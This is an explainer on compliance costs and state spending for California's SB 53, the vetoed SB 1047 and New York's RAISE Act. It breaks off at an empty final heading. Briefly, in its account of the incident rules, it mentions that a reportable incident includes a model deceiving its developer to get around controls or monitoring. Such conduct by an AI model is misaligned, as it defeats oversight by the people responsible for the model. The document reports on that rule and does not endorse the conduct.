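# Compliance cost estimates for California and New York frontier AI safety bills

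## The three bills and the duties they set

California and New York have each enacted a law on the safety of AI models trained with the most computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both came after a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. The bills address rare and severe events in which an AI model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with little human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

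Most of the duties fall on companies. A developer must publish a plan for managing such risks, publish information with each new model, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. People have argued about what these duties would cost since the first bill. Legislative staff, researchers, trade associations and AI developers have offered figures or claims, often about different versions of a bill and different kinds of cost. An estimate for a bill that requires yearly audits is of little use for a law without that requirement.

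Both laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This count includes any later training the developer does on an existing model.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills. The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, the Senate passed it a day later, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill's final text, would have regulated developers starting before they trained a model and exposed them to damages in court. In his veto message, quoted in part in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless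 of whether anyone uses it in a high-risk setting.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on that report and on parts of SB 1047. The 17 July 2025 version required independent audits starting in 2030 and set penalties of up to $10 million. Amendments on 5 September removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

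New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still considering SB 53. The text it passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled a shortened SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York's rules close to California's, so that the two states would set one benchmark, and she signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would replace it. They did so in March 2026 with a chapter amendment, New York's term for a bill that revises a law just signed. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and added a new one, much of which matches the California text word for word.

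The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed the state bills that followed SB 1047 and found that, even before SB 53 became law, legislators had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. The date of a cost estimate matters because an estimate of "the RAISE Act" from the summer of 2025 covers different duties from one made in the summer of 2026.

Congress could still displace both laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A September 2026 Senate draft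 would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress had not enacted a preemption statute by early December 2026, so California's law remains in force and New York's is still due to start in January. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) noted in October that Illinois has joined them.

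By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Agencies in both states may designate a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent to their own, and a developer that meets the federal standard then also meets the state duty.

### Who has to comply

SB 1047 covered developers based on how much computing they used for training and what it cost, regardless of their revenue. It applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. From 2027, a state agency would have set the operation thresholds each year.

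The original RAISE text worked similarly. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Each frontier model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold was $5 million for models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs.

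SB 53 introduced a revenue threshold. Before the September 2025 amendments, that threshold was $100 million, and the bill also covered some models below the computing threshold. The floor analysis of the amendments, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), records that they raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded those models. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), uses the revenue threshold to divide developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's amended law uses the same two definitions.

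Frontier developers under the revenue line have few duties. They must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, they must not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers, and must tell those staff their rights. In both states, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers. A company with small revenues and a $150 million training run would therefore have had the full set of duties under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, but has very few of them under the current laws.

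New York also requires that the model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. This requirement excludes few models that anyone can use online. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

### The duties in five texts

The cost of a duty depends largely on its timing. Building a reporting channel is mostly a one-time expense. A report due with every new model costs more for a company that releases ten models a year than for one that releases two. Yearly reviews and quarterly filings recur regardless of what the company does. For incident reports, a company pays to be prepared and then pays more only if an incident occurs.

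The table marks each duty accordingly. Its July 2025 column follows the Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, so "none listed" there means the committee named no such duty.

| Duty | Timing | SB 1047, final | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety protocol or framework | One-time to write; periodic review | Yes, before training; yearly review | Yes, with updates | Yes; yearly review | Yes, before deployment; yearly review | Yes; yearly review |
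| Shutdown capability | One-time | Yes | None listed | None | None | None |
| Test records detailed enough to replicate | Per model | Yes | None listed | None | Yes | None |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Per model | Yes | None listed | None | Yes | None |
| Transparency report | Per model | None | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Signed statement of compliance | Per model and periodic | Within 30 days of first use or release, then yearly | None listed | None | None | None |
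| Independent audit | Periodic | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
| Reports on risk from internal use | Periodic | None | Public, on the developer's own schedule | Confidential summary, by default every three months | None | Confidential summary, by default every three months |
| Incident report | Triggered by an event | 72 hours | Yes; 15 days by trade groups' account | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
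| Internal whistleblower process | One-time to set up; then periodic and triggered by reports | Yes, contractors included | Yes, with protection for contractors | Yes, for employees who handle safety risks | None | None |
| Disclosure statement | Periodic and triggered by changes | None | None listed | None | None | Every two years, or on a material change |
| Share of the regulator's costs | Periodic | None | None listed | None | None | Yes |
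| Maximum civil penalty | Triggered by a violation | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What the legislatures took out

The duties most likely to have been expensive were in SB 1047 and are absent from the two laws. Before training began, SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to promptly stop the training run, the model and every derivative of the model in its control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability for customers' workloads, and would have had to check the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. These duties involve engineering and record-keeping, and some would have fallen on cloud companies that train no frontier models.

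Audits would have been a recurring cost. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, give the auditor unredacted material, and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The audit would have covered compliance with all of the developer's safety duties under the bill, including its internal controls. The July version of SB 53 had a narrower audit requirement, starting in 2030. An auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days. The September amendments removed this requirement.

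The RAISE Act, as passed, did not require audits, though law firms have given conflicting accounts of this. The bill that went to Hochul, print 6953-B, made no provision for an auditor or an audit report. It did mention third parties in two places that could be mistaken for an audit requirement. A developer had to keep test records in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and its safety protocol had to enable "the large developer or third party" to comply with the act. Neither passage required the developer to bring in a third party. The legislature amended the bill twice before it reached that print, so some summaries may be based on an earlier version. The act as later amended does not require an audit either. Like California's law, it requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

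The ban on risky releases is harder to price than the other duties. SB 1047 barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original RAISE text had a comparable ban that also covered much internal use. The cost of a report can be estimated in staff hours, but a ban like this might cost nothing if the model is plainly safe enough, or it might force the developer to add safeguards, delay the release or shelve the model. Most covered models had by definition cost more than $100 million in computing alone, so even a short delay could cost more than the paperwork. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains such a ban.

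The amended RAISE Act reduces legal exposure by about nine-tenths compared with the original text, but it requires more filings. The amendment added a transparency report, internal-use summaries, a disclosure statement and a charge for the regulator's expenses.

### What a large developer still has to do

Both laws centre on the frontier AI framework, a published document on how the developer assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risk. It must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. California requires the developer to explain how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A document written for New York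 should therefore also satisfy California, and the difference in cost is probably some drafting time.

Neither law specifies how much testing or security a developer's framework must include. The developer decides, but failing to follow its own framework is a violation, so the cost of compliance depends partly on what it commits to. Committing to months of outside testing for each model creates more work than a less demanding framework would. A developer may revise its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Any estimate of compliance cost therefore has to assume what the framework contains.

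Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. In the report, large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps taken under the framework. Both laws let developers put this information in a system card, the description of capabilities, tests and safeguards that they commonly release with a model, instead of a separate document.

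A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless it arranges another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that schedule and give written notice, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. On the default schedule, a company covered in both states files eight summaries a year, though neither text prohibits it from sending the same summary to both.

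Incident reports are short. They include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The expense comes from determining whether an event qualifies. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report, while New York gives them 72 hours, which can start once they have enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. To meet New York's limit, a company needs engineers and lawyers who can reach a judgement over a weekend. Trade groups had complained that even California's 15 days might not be enough for an investigation to establish the facts.

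How often developers must report depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which legislators narrowed. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act included events such as the theft of model weights or the failure of a key control, if these showed an increased risk of critical harm. The enacted laws mostly require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. One category requires no casualty. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category is the most likely to produce reports in an ordinary year.

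Only California requires a whistleblower process. A large developer must offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and share disclosures and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. The channel is for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may be a small group even in a big company. SB 1047 would have opened its channel to contractors' staff as well and required the developer to keep the records for seven years.

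New York adds a disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must have on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its significant owners and three contact persons, and it lasts two years unless ownership of the model or other material facts change sooner. Filing it is clerical work. The developer must also pay a pro rata assessment, which divides the regulator's running costs among the companies it oversees. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, may add reporting requirements by rule, so New York's duties could grow without a new statute.

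For a developer that already complies with SB 53, the RAISE Act adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a second recipient for filings, the disclosure statement and the assessment. The framework and the transparency reports, which involve most of the writing, should carry over with modest changes.

### Penalties

SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of that cost, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages, punitive damages and legal fees.

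The original RAISE Act set flat ceilings of $10 million and $30 million and dropped the condition that harm or imminent danger be present. The July version of SB 53 set penalties from $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the risk of harm and whether the developer knew of the violation. The enacted version allows at most $1 million per violation. The amended RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Only the state can sue for these penalties.

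The smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer would have revenue just over $500 million, so one violation at the $1 million maximum would cost it about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations can add up, but a single penalty is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

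### Six things that people call the cost

State spending is what public agencies pay to carry out a law, including the cost of staff to read incident reports, lawyers to enforce penalties, and computer systems to receive filings. A legislative fiscal analysis usually estimates only this spending, which can be high or low regardless of what compliance costs.

Compliance cost is what a regulated company spends to meet its duties, mainly in staff time and outside services. With the timings in the table, a developer's compliance cost in one year is roughly

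C = S/T + mR + P + kE

Here S is the one-time cost, spread over T years. The number of new or substantially modified frontier models in the year is m, and R is the cost of the duties attached to each. P is the cost of the periodic duties, k is the number of reportable events, and E is the cost of handling each event. The cost of staying prepared for an incident belongs in P because the company pays it even when k is zero. Two estimates made in good faith can differ because one may cover the first year and include all of S while the other covers a typical later year, or because they may assume different numbers of releases, such as two and twelve.

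The incremental cost of a law is C − B, where B, the baseline, is what the company would have spent on the same activities without the law. The baseline is the most contested quantity in the debate, since legislators in both states found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. If a company would have written a system card anyway, the card's incremental cost under SB 53 is only that of the extra legal review and any section the company would have left out. The choice of baseline also depends on the question. To measure what New York adds for a company already covered in California, the baseline has to include compliance with SB 53.

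Fees are payments that the law itself requires, and New York's assessment is the only example here. Fees are a cost to the company and income to the state, so adding New York's spending on its new office to the developers' assessments counts the same money twice.

A company that complies pays no penalties, so a compliance budget that includes the statutory maximum assumes the company will break the law. The maximum is only the most that a violation can cost. The expected cost of penalties is the likely amount multiplied by the chance that the company commits a violation and the state discovers and pursues it.

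A law can also have wider economic effects that do not appear in the regulated company's accounts, such as investment that goes elsewhere, startups that are never founded, and products that are delayed or never released. These effects can fall on firms the law does not cover, and they can be far larger than compliance costs. They are also much harder to observe, because they depend on what investors and founders would have done without the law. A full assessment would weigh them against the harm the law prevents, which compliance cost estimates leave out.

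## What the state fiscal analyses counted

California's official cost figures for SB 53 are estimates of public spending. In 2025, legislative staff estimated that state agencies would need a few million dollars a year to carry out the bill's safety provisions. They did not estimate what developers would spend, and the state's procedure for measuring costs to business did not apply.

### How a committee arrives at a figure

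A California bill normally goes first to policy committees, which debate its merits, and then to an appropriations committee, which reviews its cost. In CalMatters' hearing transcript *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), Senator Anna Caballero explains that bills go onto the suspense file, a list the committee considers together, if they would cost the General Fund, the state's main account for tax revenue, more than $100,000 or $150,000.

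Each agency that would have work under a bill reports the staff and contracts it would need, and the committee's analysts review the report. The analysts may print the agency's figure, a range of their own, or both. For the public computing project in SB 53, the Government Operations Agency estimated $2.5 million, while the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars.

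Agencies have a reason to estimate cautiously, since they must do the work with whatever money they receive. The Department of Justice told the committee that it could not absorb SB 53's costs and would need new funding to carry out the bill. It gave much the same warning about a bill on AI systems for children, which it expected to cost about $500,000 or less after amendments, according to an analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The warning looks routine and is not evidence that SB 53 was unusually expensive.

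Several entries in the SB 53 analysis have no total. The Labor Commissioner's cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules was "unknown but potentially significant", because it would depend on how many violations occurred and how much work each one took. For the courts, the committee gave only an hourly cost of about $1,000 for courtroom time. The committee called such items "cost pressures", meaning demands on a budget that a bill may create without ordering the spending.

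The state fiscal analyses counted only public money. The Department of Justice's estimate included the cost of publishing an annual report, which would have drawn on summaries of the independent audits that the bill then included. The analyses left out the auditors' fees, which developers would have paid, and the time engineers and lawyers would spend writing a safety protocol or a transparency report.

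### Why there is no official figure for developers

California's formal procedure for estimating what a rule costs businesses covers regulations that agencies adopt, not bills that the legislature passes. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Administrative Procedure Act* (2026), an agency that proposes a "major regulation" must prepare a standardized regulatory impact assessment and submit it to the Department of Finance for review. The assessment covers jobs, the competitive position of Californian businesses, and the costs and benefits of alternatives. Agencies submit hundreds of regulations a year, of which generally fewer than a dozen are major. They have prepared assessments for 94 major regulations since 2014.

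A regulation is major if its economic impact on businesses and individuals in the state exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period up to a year after the regulation is fully in place. The agency calculates this impact by adding costs and benefits. The committee's analysis quotes an example from the research organisation RAND, in which a regulation has $26 million in benefits and $25 million in costs. Its impact is $51 million, so it needs the full assessment even though its net benefit is only $1 million.

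Crossing the threshold therefore does not show that compliance is expensive. If an AI safety regulation cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, its expected benefit would be $50 million a year, and almost any compliance cost would put it over the threshold.

In February 2026, Senator Wiener introduced SB 1123, under which agencies would offset benefits against costs when deciding whether a regulation is major. A business coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had both opposed SB 53, argued that the change would effectively end assessments of major regulations, because an agency could avoid one by predicting large benefits.

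Regulations below the threshold get a shorter analysis on a standard form. This analysis also covers jobs and businesses, but the Department of Finance mainly reviews the costs to state and local government.

SB 53 writes the developers' duties into statute, so they took effect without a regulation and neither kind of analysis was due. The July 2025 version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, and a regulation that brought in more companies would have needed at least the shorter form. The September amendments replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature, so any change in scope now requires another bill. The Office of Emergency Services can still adopt regulations, for example to accept a federal incident-reporting standard, but that would be more likely to reduce developers' costs than to raise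 them.

### SB 53 before and after the September amendments

The version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations heard on 20 August 2025 gave the Department of Justice nearly all of the safety work. The department would have set up a channel for incident reports, reviewed the reports, investigated, published an annual report and taken developers to court. It expected to spend about $1.1 million in the fiscal year ending in June 2026 and $2 million a year after that on outside consultants and eight positions, which included attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The later figure comes to $250,000 a year per position, consultants included. The first-year figure is about half as large, which would fit a law that took effect in January, halfway through the fiscal year.

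The amendments of 5 September moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. In its revised comments, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations thought the office might need low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing, and perhaps a significant one-time sum for computer systems. The Department of Technology's new task of reviewing the law's definitions could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The Department of Justice remained responsible for lawsuits and a report on whistleblower disclosures. The committee no longer gave a firm figure for that department's costs, but expected at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if the department hired enforcement staff.

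The total under the revised ranges appears similar to the August figure or somewhat higher. Yet the same amendments dropped the audits and left fewer companies with the full set of duties, which must have lowered the expected cost to industry. The state estimate does not follow private cost because it depends on the work officials do, and an official needs about as long to read a ten-page summary whether the developer spent a week or a year on the testing behind it.

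The two houses also published different figures for the amended bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the September text, which sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but repeats the August estimate for a version in which the Department of Justice ran the reporting system. Its $2 million figure therefore applies to the earlier version, and it gives no estimate for the Office of Emergency Services.

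### What the budget provided

The fiscal analyses were forecasts, and California has since decided how much to spend. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) describes the agreement that legislative leaders and the governor reached in June 2026. The table compares the agreement's safety items with the two forecasts.

| Agency | Forecast, August 2025 | Forecast, September 2025 | Budget, 2026-27 |
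|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year; eight positions | At least the low hundreds of thousands, if it hires enforcement staff | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year; eight positions |
| Office of Emergency Services | None listed | Perhaps the low millions a year, plus one-time costs | $618,000 a year; two positions |
| Department of Technology | None listed | Perhaps hundreds of thousands a year | One permanent position, plus $360,000 once |

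The amounts total about $3.18 million for 2026-27 and about $2.72 million each year after, plus the pay of one technology manager at the Department of Technology in every year. The budget provides for 11 positions in all. The money all comes from the General Fund, so California taxpayers pay for the oversight and developers pay no fee.

The division of funding between the agencies differs from the September forecast. The Office of Emergency Services received well under the low millions of dollars that the Assembly's analysts had thought possible. Its two employees have to run the channel for incident reports, receive confidential summaries of risk from internal use of models, and help produce an annual report to the legislature. A team this small would make sense if the state expects few reports, which is plausible because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

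The Department of Justice received almost everything it had asked for in August 2025, even though much of the work in that request had moved elsewhere. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) describes the eight positions only as staff for implementing SB 53. The department may want a larger enforcement team than the September analysis assumed, or it may have carried its earlier request forward. Budget staff called the request roughly consistent with the estimates from the bill's passage, but it is close only to the August estimate.

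The same staff identified the Office of Emergency Services as the exception. The administration had told them that the bill's fiscal analysis omitted the office's costs because of late amendments. The Senate's floor analysis did omit them, but the Assembly's version included a range.

According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), the Department of Technology will review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, assess risks to the state, follow federal and international standards, and consult researchers, companies and civil society. Its new manager will coordinate with the other agencies, and the one-time $360,000 will pay for temporary staff or consultants. The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027.

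For comparison, the June 2026 budget also gave the Department of Justice $1.2 million a year to enforce a separate law, the California AI Transparency Act. California's spending on SB 53 is about the cost of adding a small team to existing agencies.

### The public computing project

The largest single figure in the August analysis is for CalCompute, not for regulating developers. CalCompute is a public cloud computing cluster, provided for in SB 53, that would give researchers the computing power they need for AI work. The law creates a consortium to design the cluster, but not build it, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature provides the money.

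The Government Operations Agency estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million in total, for expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project and write the report. It gave the committee no breakdown, but expected to rely on contract workers because the deadline was short. The estimate excludes travel and other expenses for the consortium's members, which the committee thought might reach the low tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate did not change in September because the amendments did not affect this work.

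Running the cluster would be a further expense. If the cluster went to the University of California, the university could face costs, partly covered by private donations, that the committee called unknown but potentially significant.

The planning estimate and the Department of Justice's first-year estimate total $3.6 million, about 70 percent of it for computing. Citing that total as the first-year cost of AI safety oversight would overstate the cost more than threefold. The three agency items in the 2026-27 budget fund safety oversight, not CalCompute.

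SB 1047 also included a CalCompute project. In the version Wiener introduced in February 2024, the Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create the cluster itself, a larger undertaking than designing a framework for one.

### SB 1047's regulator and its fees

As introduced, California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), would have created a dedicated regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the Department of Technology. Developers would have sent the division signed certifications, their safety protocols and reports of safety incidents. The division would have reviewed the yearly certifications, published summaries of its findings and issued guidance that developers had to follow.

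The bill allowed the division to charge fees for this work, so the companies it oversaw would have paid at least some of the cost. The fees would have gone into a special account, the Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, and the division could have spent them only after the legislature appropriated the money. The legislature might also have had to provide other money for the first months, before any fees came in.

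LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the Senate Appropriations Committee voted seven to none on 6 May 2024 to put the bill on its suspense file, with a hearing set for 16 May. By the test Caballero described, the committee must have expected the bill to cost the General Fund more than about $100,000. A single employee would be enough to exceed that threshold at the Department of Justice's later average of $250,000 per position.

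The bill's July 2024 text moved the division to the Government Operations Agency and placed it under a new Board of Frontier Models, but kept the fund for fees. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1047*, a committee analysis of these changes, the division could have updated the definition of a covered model from 2027. Amendments in August, as the bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee, removed the division and gave some of its functions to the Government Operations Agency. An estimate from May 2024 would therefore have covered a regulator that was no longer in the bill Newsom vetoed.

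### New York's assessment

New York's amended RAISE Act revives the idea that developers should pay for their own oversight. The New York State Senate's text requires the Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. Direct costs would include the salaries of staff who read incident reports, and indirect costs would normally include part of the department's rent, management and computer systems. California treats such costs as public spending.

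One developer's yearly assessment is

A = w × F

where F is what the state spends on administering the act in that year, and w is the developer's share. The shares of all large frontier developers add up to one, so together they pay the whole of F.

The act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. A developer with $60 billion in revenue would pay the same as one with $600 million if the department divides the cost equally, and a hundred times as much if it divides the cost by revenue. The choice matters little to the largest developers, whose revenues far exceed the budget of a small state office, but it could matter to a company just above the $500 million line. Each new company that crosses the line reduces what the others owe, unless its filings add as much to the office's costs as it pays in fees.

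A developer cannot lower its assessment much by complying cheaply, because F depends on the regulator's workload. The office has to build systems for incident reports and confidential summaries, review the reports, publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and produce an annual report from January 2028. It must also review incident reports from smaller frontier developers and may review those from the public, but only the large developers pay for that work. The assessment probably does not cover the cost of lawsuits, since it is for administering the act and the Attorney General brings the lawsuits.

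The act does not cap F. For each reporting duty that the office adds by rule, a large developer would pay both its own staff to prepare the extra report and a share of the wages of the officials who read it.

To work with frontier models in New York, companies must pay their assessments as well as file the disclosure statement. If a company pays late, the office may hold a hearing and levy an amount equal to the assessments owed.

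### The proposed AI commission

A state might spend much more on a regulator with the power to intervene. Before supporters of a California ballot measure gather signatures, the state's independent fiscal analyst and its Department of Finance estimate the measure's effect on public finances. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the department jointly assessed a proposed measure to create a California AI Safety Commission. They expected it to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, at least several times the 2026-27 budget for SB 53.

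The difference comes from what the regulator would do. The agencies that carry out SB 53 mostly receive and review documents and write reports. The commission would have seven members and a staff with specialist knowledge of AI. It would register companies, decide each year which ones to regulate, and issue or revoke annual certifications based on their plans for preventing harm. It would also review notices of planned increases in AI capability and could delay some of the increases. Its other work would include investigations, audits, emergency orders and the certification of independent evaluators.

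The Legislative Analyst's Office did not break the total down by task, and warned that it would depend on how many companies the commission regulated, how it used its powers and how much of the measure the courts upheld. The estimate also includes likely work for the Department of Justice and the courts, because private individuals and organisations could sue to enforce the measure. "Tens of millions" is therefore a rough order of magnitude for a much more intrusive system than the ones in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

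Developers would pay for most of the commission, as they will for New York's office. Each company would pay a registration fee that rises with its California revenue, and then a yearly assessment of up to 0.5 percent of that revenue, or up to $5 million for a company with $1 billion in California revenue. Some companies would instead pay according to what they spend on AI research and development in the state. In New York, by contrast, the regulator's expenses determine the total that developers pay. Penalties would provide additional income for the commission. If the registration fees were too small to set it up, the state could lend it up to $10 million of General Fund money. The commission would have to pay back the loan, plus interest, no later than three years after the first yearly assessments.

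The analysts also wrote that developers could respond to the measure by changing their research, hiring or investment in California, and that lower profits or employment there would reduce state and local tax revenue. They called this outcome uncertain and put no figure on it. They raised it because of its effect on public finances, and did not estimate what companies would spend on compliance.

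## Estimating developers' compliance hours with language models

California's fiscal analyses cover only the state's own spending. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart, who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), had several large language models read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many staff hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

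### How Rinehart got the numbers

Rinehart asked each model to read the act and estimate the hours a "frontier model company" would need to comply in the first year and in each later year. He reported the lowest and highest estimates. He called the method similar to one he had tried in March 2025, when he told the models to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company. This technique, persona prompting, is meant to make a model work through the tasks such a person would face.

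At 2,080 hours per full-time employee, the first-year range equals about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees, and the range for later years equals about 0.1 to 0.8. Rinehart described the first year as "effectively requiring a full-time employee".

The range only marks the lowest and highest of a handful of answers from language models. Unlike a margin of error, it has no stated chance of containing the true value. Asking another model could widen the range but not narrow it.

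### How one total breaks down by duty

*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a publicly shared answer from Anthropic's model Claude, appears to be one of the outputs behind the estimate. It is written as a compliance officer's assessment for a frontier model company. Its highest figure for later years, 1,600 hours, is also the top of Rinehart's range.

Claude divided the bill into eight groups of duties, split most of them into tasks, and gave each task a range of hours. For example, it estimated that the safety protocol would take 400 to 600 hours in the first year: 80 to 120 for legal work, 200 to 300 for technical drafting, 60 to 80 for coordination with senior managers, and 60 to 100 for documentation and review. Claude gave no source for these figures and did not explain why the legal work should take 80 hours rather than 30 or 300.

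The table lists all eight groups. The last column shows which were still in the bill when the legislature passed it in June 2025.

| Duty | First year (hours) | Each later year (hours) | In the text as passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | 400 to 600 | 80 to 120 | Yes |
| Records of protocols and tests | 200 to 300 | 100 to 150 | Yes |
| Publication and copies for the state | 150 to 200 | 60 to 80 | Yes |
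| Yearly outside audit | 300 to 400 | 200 to 280 | No |
| Incident reporting | 100 to 150 | 50 to 80 | Yes |
| Employee protections | 200 to 250 | 60 to 80 | No |
| Legal and compliance infrastructure | 400 to 500 | 200 to 250 | In part |
| Duties before training a first frontier model | 150 to 200 | 50 to 75 | No |
| **Sum of the lines** | 1,900 to 2,600 | 800 to 1,115 | |
| **Total that Claude stated** | 2,100 to 2,800 | 1,200 to 1,600 | |

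The stated totals do not equal the sum of the lines above them. In the first year, the difference is 200 hours at both ends of the range. In later years, it is 400 to 485 hours, which makes the stated total 43 to 50 percent too high. If the 1,600 hours in Rinehart's range came from this answer, the top of that range is partly the result of an addition error.

The last duty in the table also cannot apply to every developer, because it covers a company that is about to train its first frontier model. Claude marked it "if applicable". For a company that already has such a model, the lines that apply add up to 1,750 to 2,400 hours in the first year.

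### Which version of the bill the models read

Rinehart's article appeared on 11 June 2025, shortly before the legislature passed the final version of the bill. It describes penalties of 5 percent of a developer's computing costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, as in the original March 2025 text on the New York State Senate's website. Claude's answer lists maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and its section numbers match a later version, Senate bill 6953-A, so the article and the answer describe different versions. If other models read the original text, some of the spread in the estimates comes from that difference.

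The legislature passed a third version, which is reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). It has no yearly audit, no section on employee protections and no duties for companies that have yet to train their first frontier model. Removing those three items from Claude's estimate lowers it to between 1,250 and 1,750 hours in the first year and between 490 and 680 in later years. The passed version also lacks an earlier provision against contract terms that waive or shift liability. Claude had allowed 150 to 200 hours for reviewing and revising contracts, and removing those hours lowers the first-year figure to between 1,100 and 1,550, a little over half of the total Claude stated.

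Even the lower figure does not reflect the act as amended in 2026. Claude's list omits the filings that the amendment added and includes time for detailed test records that the act no longer requires.

### What the hours leave out

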